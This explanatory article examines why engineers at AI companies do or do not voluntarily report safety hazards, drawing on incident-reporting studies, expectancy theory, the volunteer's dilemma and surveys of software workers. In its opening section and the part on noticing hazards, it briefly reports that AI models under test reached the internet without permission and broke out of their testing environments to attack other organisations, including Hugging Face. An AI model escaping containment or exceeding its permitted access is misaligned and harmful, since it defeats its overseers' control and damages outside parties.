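# Voluntary safety reporting by AI engineers: who reports, who stays silent, and how self-selection biases the record

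## What a voluntary safety report is and who can make one

A voluntary safety report is an account of a hazard, near miss, incident or breach of rules, given by someone who works with a hazardous technology and was free to withhold it. The best-known scheme is in US aviation, where pilots and other staff have been sending in reports since 1975. The practice is much newer in artificial intelligence (AI). Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine safety-critical industries and noted that AI still had no wide-scale incident reporting. Engineers who build and test AI systems often see a hazard before anyone else, and many of the reporting routes open to them are voluntary.

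Suppose an engineer at an AI company has two weeks to test whether a new model can help someone break into computer systems. On the fourth day, a manager stops the test to keep to the release date, and the company releases the model with most of the test tasks not run. The engineer can mention this to a colleague, object to the manager, call the company's hotline, write to a regulator, go to a journalist, resign, or do nothing. A reporting channel is a defined route for a safety report, such as the manager, the hotline, the regulator's online form, or an independent body set up for the purpose. A chat with a colleague is not a channel, and a resignation without an explanation is not a report, though colleagues may read it as one.

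DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes two employees who emailed top executives at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Later, in July 2026, models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including the AI start-up Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

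### The basic distinctions

Safety specialists sort events by how close they came to causing harm. In the longer version of their study, Wei and Heim (2025) use four grades. A hazard is a set of conditions or capabilities that enables a system to cause harm. In the engineer's case, it might be the model's ability to write working attack code. Once the company releases the model, the hazard becomes a "situation", because it is now in an environment where it could cause harm. If a criminal uses the model to attack a bank and the bank's defences happen to hold, the attack is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the criminal steals money, the attack is a harm event. Wei and Heim count both near misses and harm events as incidents. Other writers exclude near misses, and there is no generally accepted definition of an AI incident.

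The shortened test doesn't fit neatly into any of the four grades. It leaves a gap in what the company knows about its model and may breach the company's own testing rules. An engineer may find no place to report it on a form designed for harmful events.

Whether a report is voluntary or mandatory depends largely on how serious the event was. Mandatory reports are those required by a government or other authority, which may penalize failure to report, and they generally cover serious harm. Hazards and near misses are far more common and are mostly reported through voluntary schemes. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. Even when reporting is mandatory, an event's only witness still has a good deal of choice about whether to report it.

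The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and promises to protect that person's identity, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it. The American Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) combines the two. NASA runs it, promises reporters confidentiality, and removes their identities before passing on the data. NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* argues that people will generally share what they know if they can count on remaining confidential and, in the end, anonymous. That is the operator's view of its own scheme, and it concerns an industry with a great many pilots. If only three people at an AI company knew how long a test was meant to last, leaving the name off a report that mentions the planned length would do little to hide who wrote it.

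Reports can also be internal, made to a manager or a company hotline, or external, made to a regulator, a journalist or some other outsider. People often report internally first and externally later. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half of them made their first report to an outsider, and more than 80 percent made their last report to one. The sample came from lists of well-known cases, which probably makes external reporting look more common than it is, because problems fixed internally seldom become well known. However, Beri and Baker point out that other research on whistleblowers has found the same shift from internal to external reporting.

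A safety report also differs from an accusation. MITRE's *Engaging Employees to Advance Safety* (2022), an American non-profit's brochure for reporting programmes, gives an example of a report that accuses nobody, in which an employee notices that a control panel door will not stay shut, sends in a photograph, and suggests a repair. In whistleblowing, a member of an organisation discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, but in practice whistleblowing programmes concentrate on wrongdoing. Beri and Baker define a whistleblower programme as an office that handles tips, by which they mean information about wrongdoing. Wei and Heim exclude whistleblowing systems from their study on the grounds that these often exist to enforce the law and mostly collect information about things other than incidents.

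The engineer could use the same facts to write a safety report, such as "The test ended on day four with most tasks unrun," or an accusation, such as "My manager buried the test to protect the release date." The accusation gives the manager a reason to retaliate, which means punishing the engineer for reporting, with anything from exclusion from projects to dismissal. The wording may also matter legally. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as safeguards for people who report misconduct, illegal activities, fraud or other wrongdoing, and a dangerous decision may be none of these.

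### Reports by engineers and disclosures by companies

Most of the debate about AI incident reporting concerns what companies should disclose rather than what an engineer might report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* states that developers deliberately disclose most of what outsiders learn about their practices, while employees disclose information only in exceptional circumstances. The Hugging Face attack produced both kinds of account, a technical report that OpenAI published and the two employees' emails, which a newspaper obtained.

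By November 2025, according to Wei and Heim, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, meaning models with many different uses. The mandates they describe in China, the EU and California require companies to report. In the research proposals they give as examples, developers report to governments, users complain to a national or international body, developers share dangerous test results among themselves, or governments exchange information. None of these proposals provides a channel for a company's own engineers. Such channels exist in other industries but are uncommon. Of the 28 reporting systems that Wei and Heim classify in those industries, four take reports from employees, three in aviation and one on the railways.

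Even when a company has a duty to report, its engineers can still choose whether to speak up. The company can report only what someone inside it knows and mentions, so a mandatory report to a regulator may well begin as a voluntary report to a manager. A law on company reporting may never mention these individuals, but it depends on their willingness to report.

Engineers and companies also have different things to lose. A company's worries include fines, lawsuits and trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), names the exposure of intellectual property as one cause of under-reporting, where some reportable events go unreported. It gives as a counterexample European aviation law, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, the removal of names, and just culture, a rule that employers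 punish reckless or deliberate breaches but not honest errors. The paper suggests something similar for the reporting duty that the EU's AI Act places on providers of AI systems. But an engineer may mainly fear the provider itself, and a regulator's leniency towards the company would not reduce that fear.

### Seven choices in the design of a reporting system

Wei and Heim use seven dimensions to describe any incident reporting system. They wrote for policymakers and did not set out to explain individual behaviour, so the right-hand column below, which applies their definitions to the engineer with the shortened test, is an inference.

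| Dimension | Options | What it means for the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from events, or accountability for harm | Whether her report is likely to get someone punished |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, industry employees, governments | Whether she may use the system at all, and who will read what she writes |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Whether her concern counts |
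| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Whether she must wait for harm before she can report |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether she has a choice, if the duty is hers and not her employer's |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Who could retaliate against her |
| Post-reporting actions | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Whether anything will come of it |

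The type of incident and the level of risk determine what belongs in the system, so they affect the engineer mainly by determining whether she has anything to report. Anonymity, who receives the report, the policy goal and the action that follows directly affect what she stands to gain or lose. Enforcement matters to her only where the duty to report falls on her personally.

The evidence for this ordering comes from other occupations. Wei and Heim report that 72 percent of physicians in one survey would be more likely to file incident reports if lawyers could not obtain them for use in court. They also say that people trust the aviation scheme partly because NASA does not regulate airlines and so cannot penalise those who write to it. A regulator that wants to learn from voluntary reports and also to fine those responsible will therefore put off the people who know most. Wei and Heim found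 few systems that attempt both.

Anonymity may matter most to an individual reporter, but writers on AI have paid it the least attention. Of the more than 30 articles on AI incident reporting that Wei and Heim reviewed, 21 did not discuss whether reporters would be anonymous, 18 left open whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 did not cover what would happen after a report. Leaving out anonymity is understandable in a proposal about companies, since a company can hardly report its own accident anonymously, but an engineer would want to know whether a report would be anonymous before writing one.

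### From event to record

An event appears in a collection of reports only if someone notices it, judges it reportable and reports it, and a recipient then records it. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, applied a similar "filter model" to American workplace injury statistics, tracing how cases disappear at successive stages of documentation. They found that workers repeatedly risked adverse consequences by trying to complete the steps, and that the systems for ensuring the steps were completed were weak or absent.

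The engineer noticed the shortened test because she had read the plan. A colleague who saw only the results file might have assumed the test was complete and never considered reporting it.

People who notice a problem may also fail to take it seriously. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the attack. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission weeks beforehand, and on-call staff who investigated a later alert decided that the evaluation could continue. The company wrote that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. Deciding not to halt a test differs from deciding not to report it, but the episode shows that trained people can know the facts and still underestimate how serious they are.

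The best figures on this second step come from hospitals. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) took a list of patients harmed in hospital, compiled for an earlier review, and checked whether the hospitals' own systems contained the same events. About half were missing, HHS OIG reported in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025). In many cases staff did not consider the event to be harm, or said that capturing it was not standard practice. According to the trade publication TechTarget, staff did not regard 46 percent of the missed events as harm; for instance, they saw known complications and side effects as part of the normal course of care. In a 2012 review, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, HHS OIG found that hospitals had captured only 14 percent of events. Administrators classed 61 percent of all the events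 in that review as ones that staff did not perceive as reportable.

These explanations came from the hospitals, and it is more comfortable to say that an event didn't seem to count than to admit being afraid to report it. Fear may therefore play a larger part than the figures suggest. But the hospitals' explanation is probably at least partly true, and AI engineers have even less guidance than nurses because their field has not agreed on what an incident is.

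The engineer faces the choice people usually mean by "speaking up" only at the third step. She has seen the event and thinks it matters, and she weighs the risk and effort of reporting it against what a report might achieve. According to Wei and Heim, individuals and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting. Wei and Heim also mention the work of filling in the report as a deterrent.

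A report can be lost after an engineer makes it. If she tells her manager in a corridor, she has reported the event, but nobody searching a database a year later will find it. Reports can get lost in formal channels too. One security researcher told the New York Times, in a story carried by DT Next, that a report to OpenAI's programme for outside bug-hunters languished until he contacted friends at the company and its head of security directly.

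The reporting probability for a given kind of event is the chance that such an event ends up as a report, and it depends on all of these steps. A company's hotline may be empty because the company frightened its engineers, didn't tell them what counts, or lost their reports, or because there was nothing to report. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what leads people who have seen a hazard to report it, and what readers can infer from the reports when only some of the people who could have made one did.

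## Expectancy theory and other explanations of the decision to report

Psychologists, economists and sociologists have offered several explanations of why people who notice a problem at work report it or keep quiet. Researchers have tested these explanations on procurement officers, students, workers in dangerous jobs and laboratory volunteers, but none of the tests covered here involved AI engineers. The explanations still matter to AI companies because they lead to different advice. If engineers stay silent because nothing ever gets fixed, the company should fix the problems they report and tell them when it has. If they stay silent because each assumes a colleague has already spoken up, the company should make someone responsible for reporting.

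### Vroom's expectancy theory

The psychologist Victor Vroom published expectancy theory in 1964 to explain motivation at work. He proposed that people choose the action they believe will bring them the most satisfaction, and he divided that belief into parts that can vary separately.

For the engineer whose two-week test of a new model ended on day four, expectancy is her belief that trying to report will produce a report that someone receives and understands. Instrumentality is her belief that such a report will lead to a given outcome, such as the company running the remaining tests. Valence is how much she wants or dreads that outcome.

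*Assessing the predictive validity of expectancy theory for academic performance*, an article that tests the theory on students, sets out how Vroom combined these. The engineer multiplies the valence of each outcome by its instrumentality and adds up the results, which gives the value to her of a successful report. She then multiplies this total by her expectancy. Vroom called the answer the "force" to act:

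Force to report = expectancy × the sum over all outcomes of (instrumentality × valence)

She works out the same figure for her other options, including silence, and takes the one with the highest score.

All of these quantities are beliefs, which may differ from the terms of a policy. Tumuramye, Ntayi and Muhwezi (2018), in *Whistle-blowing intentions and behaviour in Ugandan public procurement*, describe a man who exposed a fraud at a cobalt company, lost his job, and never received the 5 percent of the recovered money that he was due by law. Ugandans who have heard the story may well think the chance of a reward is near zero, despite the law.

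### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the engineer is fairly sure she can get a report through, so her expectancy is 0.9. She thinks a report might lead to four things: a repair (here, the company completing the tests), respect from some colleagues, retaliation, and friction with her team. Staying silent scores zero.

| Outcome | Instrumentality | Valence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
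| Repair | 0.2 | +10 | +2.0 |
| Respect | 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 |
| Retaliation | 0.1 | −30 | −3.0 |
| Friction | 0.6 | −3 | −1.8 |
| Sum | | | −2.2 |

The force to report is 0.9 × −2.2, or −1.98. That is below zero, so she keeps quiet.

Beri and Baker looked for what had discouraged the 30 whistleblowers in their sample. They found social pressure in at least 47 percent of cases, the prospect of retaliation in at least 43 percent, and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40 percent. These are minimum figures because the sources often did not mention discouragements.

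The company could try to change the engineer's mind in several ways:

| Change | Sum | Force to report |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | −1.98 |
| A simpler form raises expectancy to 1 | −2.2 | −2.20 |
| The chance of repair rises to 0.6 | +1.8 | +1.62 |
| The chance of retaliation falls to 0.02 | +0.2 | +0.18 |
| The chance of retaliation falls to zero | +0.8 | +0.72 |

The simpler form makes matters slightly worse, because the engineer is now certain to bring about consequences that she would, on balance, rather avoid. Expectancy cannot be negative, so no improvement to the form can make a negative sum positive.

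That conclusion needs a qualification, because forms take time to fill in. Vroom's formula can count the lost time as a separate result of trying to report, and a simpler form would reduce it. That could persuade someone who expects the other results to be slightly positive on balance but was put off by the paperwork. It would do little for someone who fears for her job. If so, simpler forms will mostly bring in uncontroversial reports, like the one about a panel door that will not stay shut, and few that embarrass a manager.

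Raising the chance of repair helps more than cutting the chance of retaliation, but this depends on what the engineer believes at the start. Each percentage point of retaliation affects her decision three times as much as a percentage point of repair, but she puts the chance of retaliation at only 10%, so the company can cut it by at most ten points. If she thought retaliation as likely as not, the sum would be −6.2 even with a guaranteed repair, and the company would have to deal with retaliation first. A company can't tell which problem it has without finding out what its engineers believe.

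Two people with the same beliefs can also reach different decisions. A colleague who valued the repair at 25 instead of 10 would have a force of +0.72 and would report. Reports would then come disproportionately from people who care a great deal about testing.

### Tests of the theory

Tumuramye and colleagues ran one of the few tests of expectancy theory that concern reporting. They selected 118 government bodies in Uganda, aimed to question three people in each, and obtained 222 usable questionnaires from 70 of the bodies. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about retaliation and reward, and the researchers used the combined score as a measure of "whistle-blowing expectancy". This score had a correlation of 0.357 with whistleblowing intentions and behaviour. When the researchers also accounted for the institutions that support whistleblowers and the ethical climate of the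 respondent's workplace, all three factors had similar standardised coefficients, between 0.26 and 0.30, and together they explained about 30 percent of the variation in whistleblowing intentions and behaviour.

This is modest evidence that expected consequences matter. It does not test Vroom's formula, because the expectancy score covers only reward and retaliation, omits whether a report would get through, and does not multiply anything. The researchers also combined intentions and behaviour in a single scale and took every measure from the same questionnaire, so a person who generally thinks well of their employer might score highly on all of them.

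Hanscom (2020), in *Using Expectancy Theory to Examine Occupational Future Time Perspective with Safety Motivation*, came closer to Vroom's own concepts but studied safe working in general instead of reporting. Hanscom surveyed 650 people whose jobs involved some risk to themselves or the public, most of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The survey measured expectancy, instrumentality and valence separately, and Hanscom compared them with how often people said they took various safety actions. The closest measure to voluntary reporting was a group of questions on "safety initiative", which covered trying to change unsafe procedures and making suggestions.

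Expectancy was the best predictor of safety initiative, with a standardised coefficient of 0.50, which Hanscom counts as a large effect. Instrumentality came next at 0.31. Valence had no detectable effect, perhaps because nearly everyone rated the outcomes of working safely highly, so the ratings varied too little to predict initiative.

The figure for expectancy is probably too high. Hanscom asked people whether they were capable of 13 safety behaviours and then how often they did them, so someone whose job gives them no say over procedures would score low on both. Making a safety suggestion is also usually less dangerous than reporting that a manager stopped a test. When people have little to fear, the sum in Vroom's formula is likely to be positive, which is when greater confidence in getting through should make them more likely to speak up.

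*Assessing the predictive validity* followed Vroom's method most closely, though its subject was far from safety. The researchers asked 123 American undergraduates to imagine getting an A in each of four courses, list up to seven consequences of each A, and rate them from −10 to +10. Vroom's formula predicted how many hours a student spent on one course compared with another, although it explained only about 6 percent of the variation. It did not predict grades. A shorter formula, which left out instrumentality and multiplied expectancy by how much the student wanted the A, predicted both hours and grades.

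The failure to predict grades may not matter much for reporting, because Vroom meant to explain choices and effort, and a grade also depends on ability. The success of the shorter formula is a bigger problem for the theory. It suggests that people may rely on a general sense of how much they want an outcome, rather than going through its consequences one at a time as the engineer does in the worked example.

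Letting engineers write their own list of outcomes, as the student study did with its participants, could improve surveys. Researchers have usually supplied the list, and the one earlier study known to have let participants write their own found that the theory worked better that way. A questionnaire for AI engineers that listed dismissal but not exclusion from the next big project might miss what they fear most.

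### Do people really calculate?

Many people who report wrongdoing seem to do so because they think it is right. Beri and Baker found a moral motive in at least 87 percent of their cases, compared with a financial motive in 27 percent and a grudge in at least 33 percent. They also cite a study in which pharmaceutical whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, even though they stood to receive a share of any money recovered. Such people might say they never weighed anything up before reporting.

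A defender of Vroom can add a sense of duty to the calculation. If the engineer would feel guilt valued at −3 for staying silent, silence no longer scores zero, and reporting, at −1.98, becomes the less unpleasant choice. But researchers who choose that value after the decision can make the theory fit any decision. To test this version of the theory, they would have to measure, before they knew who had reported, how much people would mind staying silent.

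The whistleblower cases cannot settle the matter because everyone in the sample reported. Their silent colleagues may have felt just as strong a duty but been more afraid. A better test would be whether paying people to report weakens their sense of duty. In Vroom's formula, an extra pleasant outcome can only increase the force to report, so if reporting fell after rewards were introduced, that would count against the formula. According to Beri and Baker, a review of the experiments found conflicting evidence.

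Another criticism is that people may not multiply expectancy, instrumentality and valence. Hanscom surveyed the literature and concluded that most researchers now prefer to add them, partly because multiplying would overload people's working memory. If people multiply, an engineer who is sure that a report would change nothing gets no encouragement from the prospect of a repair, however much she wants one. If they add, a strong wish for the repair can make up for a low chance of getting it, and a simpler reporting form can encourage even an engineer who expects bad consequences. The evidence does not clearly favour either method, and the student study got the same pattern of results with both.

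Most tests of the theory also make the wrong comparison. Vroom's formula ranks one person's options, but surveys like the Ugandan one compare different people. Suppose one engineer has a force of +1 to report and +3 to resign, while another has −1 to report and −3 to stay silent. The first will resign and the second will report, although the first scored higher on reporting. Surveys that compare people are therefore not strong evidence for or against the theory. *Assessing the predictive validity* cites a meta-analysis by Van Eerde and Thierry in which the theory did better, at least for effort and preferences, when researchers compared each person's own options. In the same meta-analysis, the theory predicted intentions and preferences better than actions.

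### Attitudes, norms and control

The theory of planned behaviour, set out by the psychologist Icek Ajzen in 1991, gives more weight to other people's opinions than Vroom's theory does. It explains a person's intention to act by their attitude to the action, whether they think people who matter to them would approve (the "subjective norm"), and whether they think they could do it ("perceived behavioural control"). Control resembles Vroom's expectancy and attitude covers much of what he included in his sum, so the main addition is the subjective norm.

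Vroom's theory can include colleagues' disapproval, but only as a consequence of reporting, such as friction with the team. Reporting anonymously should remove most of that friction. A norm could still stop the engineer from reporting, because she may share her colleagues' view that going to a regulator is disloyal even if they would never find out. Anonymous channels should therefore increase reporting less in a company with a strong norm against it than the consequences alone would suggest.

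Puh and Tõkke (2024), in *Employee Attitudes and Intentions Towards Whistleblowing in Estonia*, applied Ajzen's theory to a national salary survey with 8,031 respondents. Their analysis of intentions included only 4,512 of them because of missing answers. Respondents read about an employee who knows for certain that a colleague has stolen work equipment that would cost at least €1,000 to replace, though the colleague denies it. Respondents rated how much they approved of not reporting the theft and said whether they would report it.

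Attitude had by far the strongest effect. For each additional point of approval for not reporting, the intention to report was 0.32 points lower, on a scale coded from one to five. Having a secure reporting channel at work and being a manager were each associated with an intention 0.09 points higher. Employees over 45 were slightly less willing to report than the youngest group, even though their attitudes were much the same. Puh and Tõkke suggest that older employees may see more risk or feel more loyalty, but they did not measure either. The model explained 22 percent of the variation in intentions.

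Unsurprisingly, people who disapprove of silence say they would speak up. The survey did not measure norms or perceived control, which would have told us more. The small effect of secure channels is also hard to interpret, because Puh and Tõkke grouped people who did not know whether their employer had a channel with people whose employer had none. Employees who pay attention to whether a channel exists may be more willing to report anyway.

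The story also involves a theft that definitely happened and a known culprit, a colleague, so reporting it means accusing someone. The engineer can report without accusing anyone, but she may be unsure whether the missing tasks would have revealed anything. Survey respondents also risk nothing by saying they would report, and people often don't do what they intend.

### Reporting as good citizenship

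Some researchers think of voluntary safety work as a kind of citizenship, meaning useful things employees do beyond what their job requires. Hanscom distinguishes safety compliance, such as wearing protective equipment and following procedures, from two kinds of citizenship. The first, safety participation, includes helping colleagues work safely and attending optional meetings. The second, safety initiative, means trying to change how the work is done.

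People who think safety is important don't necessarily try to improve it. In Hanscom's survey, the importance people attached to safety correlated 0.53 with compliance but only 0.08 with initiative. An AI company whose engineers believe in safety and follow every testing procedure could therefore still receive few reports.

A voluntary report can be either compliance or participation. Hanscom counts reporting a violation as compliance and making a constructive suggestion as participation. An engineer who thinks her job is to run tests and somebody else is responsible for safety may see any report as a favour to the company. If her job description tells her to record every departure from the test plan, the same report becomes ordinary work, and she needs less courage or goodwill to make it.

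Social exchange theory, which the sociologist Peter Blau developed in the 1960s, holds that people return good treatment without agreeing in advance what they will give or when. An engineer whose manager has defended her, given her interesting work and listened to her might reciprocate by raising a problem she could have ignored, even if she doesn't expect the report to achieve anything. An engineer whose manager has treated her badly may do only what her contract requires.

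The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hanscom cites a 2013 study in which Conchie found that leaders could encourage safety initiative by increasing employees' intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake. Conchie linked intrinsic motivation to both whistleblowing and constructive suggestions, but found no such link for external rewards and punishments. This result fits social exchange better than a calculation of bonuses and penalties, but it would also fit a sense of duty. People who like their manager may also expect the manager to act on a report, and that expectation is instrumentality. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find managers who treat people well but never act on reports.

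### Leaving, speaking up and loyalty

An engineer can also leave, although most of these theories treat reporting and silence as the main alternatives. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when their organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives them more reason to complain.

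The possibility of exit affects voice in two opposite ways. A manager has more reason to listen to an engineer who might resign, but an engineer who can easily resign has less reason to go through an unpleasant dispute. Hirschman also pointed out that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its most determined critics.

This matters in AI because sought-after engineers have unusually good alternatives. Beri and Baker mention a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Suppose the engineer in the worked example could easily find another job, so that retaliation counts as −10 instead of −30. The force to report would rise from −1.98 to −0.18, which is almost enough to make her speak up. But the same job offers make it more attractive to leave silently,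 in which case the company loses a potential reporter and may never learn why she left. Beri and Baker also describe the AI industry as tight-knit, so an engineer who complains on her way out may worry that her next employer will hear about it.

The Estonian survey offers some support for Hirschman's view of loyalty. Puh and Tõkke found that employees who were more committed to their organisation were slightly more willing to report, by 0.07 points for each point on the commitment scale. But loyalty to the organisation can conflict with loyalty to colleagues. Tumuramye and colleagues cite research in which loyalty to co-workers could discourage reporting even in workplaces with an ethical climate that encouraged it. An engineer might want to report a shortened test because she is committed to her company's safety mission, but stay silent to protect the colleagues she works with every day.

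An employee can both speak up and leave. At least 77 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied reported while they were still employed. But a list of whistleblowers leaves out everyone who resigned without reporting, so it cannot show how often people leave instead of speaking up.

### When several people have seen the same hazard

The theories so far concern one person deciding alone. But several engineers may know about the shortened test, and each may hope that another will report it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) modeled this situation as a game and linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had observed among bystanders.

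Suppose N engineers know about the test. If at least one reports it, the company completes the test and every engineer gains U. Reporting lowers an engineer's payoff by K, which is smaller than U. If nobody reports, nobody gains anything.

A single witness will report, because U − K is better than nothing. When there are two or more, an engineer who is sure what the others will do should report if none of them will and stay silent otherwise. The group could settle on one volunteer, but everyone would prefer it to be someone else. If they cannot discuss it and nothing distinguishes one of them from the rest, the obvious solution is for each to stay silent with the same probability, q.

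For an engineer to leave the decision to chance, reporting and silence must be equally good for her. Reporting gives her U − K for certain. Silence gives her U unless all the other N − 1 engineers are silent too, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Therefore:

U − K = U × (1 − q^(N−1))

This simplifies to q^(N−1) = K/U, so q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N engineers stay silent is q^N, which equals (K/U)^(N/(N−1)).

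If reporting costs a quarter of what each person would gain, so that K/U = 0.25, the results are as follows:

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Adding witnesses makes it more likely that the hazard goes unreported, though the chance never rises above 25 percent. The expected number of reports stays at about one and a half for any group of two to ten. If engineers behaved like this, a company that received one report about a problem could not tell from it whether two people or ten had noticed the problem.

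The engineers also gain nothing from each other's presence, because each ends up on average with U − K, the same as if she had reported the problem herself.

Laboratory experiments support only part of this theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals were less likely to volunteer in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, whereas the theory predicts that it should rise. Adding some randomness to people's decisions can account for this, because a large group needs only one person who acts on impulse or misjudges the odds. *Let George Do It*, another paper on the dilemma, also notes that large groups have often overcome such problems.

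A whistleblowing experiment by Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, gives more cause for concern. One player divided a pot of money among others, and only some of them, the insiders, knew its size. Insiders could pay a small cost to reveal it. When the pot was small, revealing its size also served the insiders' own interests, because outsiders might otherwise reject a fair offer that seemed too low. When the pot was large, insiders could have only an altruistic reason to reveal its size.

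Close to 60 percent of insiders blew the whistle when nobody else could. When a second insider could also report, the figure fell to 20 percent if reporting did not benefit the insider. If the two insiders decided independently, the chance that neither reported was therefore about 64 percent, compared with 40 percent for a lone insider. There was no such fall when reporting also benefited the insider. Most hazard reports at an AI company probably resemble the first case, since the engineer bears the burden and the public gets most of the benefit. But the players had a few minutes to decide and small sums at stake, whereas engineers can talk to each other and agree who will report.

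Colleagues can also make a report more effective. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) mathematically models what happens after someone reports a violation in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, colleagues decide whether to support the reporter, although doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. The person assessing the report treats their support as a sign that the report is genuine. Support matters for violations of intermediate seriousness, because the assessor accepts reports of the most serious ones without it and dismisses reports of trivial ones regardless.

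The shortened test probably belongs in this middle group, because a manager could call it a reasonable decision about priorities. If two colleagues were willing to confirm the original plan, the engineer might raise her estimate of the chance of repair from 0.2 to 0.6, which is enough to make her report in the worked example. In Diekmann's game, the same colleagues would make her less likely to report, because one of them might report instead. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether one report is enough to get the problem fixed.

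### Where the theories disagree

Several changes that might happen at an AI company would have different effects under different theories.

| Change | More reports | The same number or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting form becomes simpler | Planned behaviour; expectancy theory if people add | Expectancy theory if people multiply and expect bad consequences |
| Staff see that reports lead to repairs | Expectancy theory | Duty, for people who would report regardless |
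| A manager treats staff well but never acts on reports | Social exchange | Expectancy theory |
| More engineers see the same hazard | The NHS model, if they will support the reporter | Volunteer's dilemma, for each engineer |
| Rival companies offer engineers jobs | Expectancy theory, because retaliation costs less | Exit and voice, if leaving replaces complaining |

In the Estonian survey, employees of organisations with 50 or more staff were slightly more willing to report than those in firms with fewer than ten. This does not contradict Diekmann, because everyone read the same story about one employee who knew of the theft, so the size of the employer varied but the number of witnesses did not.

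Companies seldom make these changes one at a time. A company that opens a hotline tends to simplify the form, promise not to retaliate and have its chief executive give a speech at the same time, so almost every theory could explain a later increase in reports. A company would learn more if it introduced the simpler form in the spring and began publishing the repairs in the autumn. If reports of minor faults rose in the spring, but reports that embarrassed managers rose only in the autumn, that would favour Vroom's original version, in which people multiply the factors, over the version in which they add them.

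## Interviews and surveys of AI and software engineers

*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) describes in-depth interviews that Manchester researcher Alessia Vlasceanu held with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could readily name problems with their systems, such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Many also wanted to add safeguards but felt unable to because of obstacles such as deadlines, tick-box compliance and employers that rewarded speed over rigour. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency", and Vlasceanu said that raising concerns in these organisations "costs you professionally".

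The university's announcement doesn't include the number of interviewees or how Vlasceanu found them, so we can't tell from it how common these experiences are. The researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings.

An engineer who cannot add a safeguard may still be able to report that it is missing. For example, if a test is shortened, an engineer with no authority to order the remaining tasks can still report that nobody ran them. Giving engineers more authority over design might bring in more reports if they keep quiet because they think a problem they can't fix isn't worth raising, but it would help less if they keep quiet because reporting damages their careers.

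For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people about how teams anticipate what could go wrong with an AI system. The interviewees included a safety lead at a large autonomous vehicle company, an engineering manager and several consultants. Some described companies with formal processes for reporting potential hazards, such as submitting a white paper. One had worked at a company that paid employees a bonus if a potential failure they had reported later occurred. This incentive is odd because an engineer whose report led to a prompt repair would presumably get no bonus.

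Some organisations had avoided looking for hazards at all because they did not want to be culpable. Information also failed to reach the people responsible for safety. One systems engineer complained that colleagues withheld details from a safety team they considered not "technical enough", and another interviewee's team usually left a designer out of discussions of hazards because "he doesn't have AI in his title". People who are left out in this way know less, so they have less to report.

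### What happens when engineers raise concerns

The fullest figures come from software workers generally. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample was 37 percent developers, 14 percent data scientists and 12 percent testers. Most of the others were project managers, consultants or people in similar roles. The survey defined ethical issues as practices, decisions or features that might harm users or society, and asked respondents about such issues in their own employer's software.

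Of the 217 respondents, 123 (57 percent) said their employer's software raised ethical concerns to some extent. Only these 123 answered the main questions about what they could do.

| Response | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|
| Felt that their opinions on ethical issues were valued | 61% of 123 |
| Could rarely or never intervene | 25% of 121 |
| Rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues | 19% of 122 |
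| Said their views rarely or never influenced the product | 27% of 116 |

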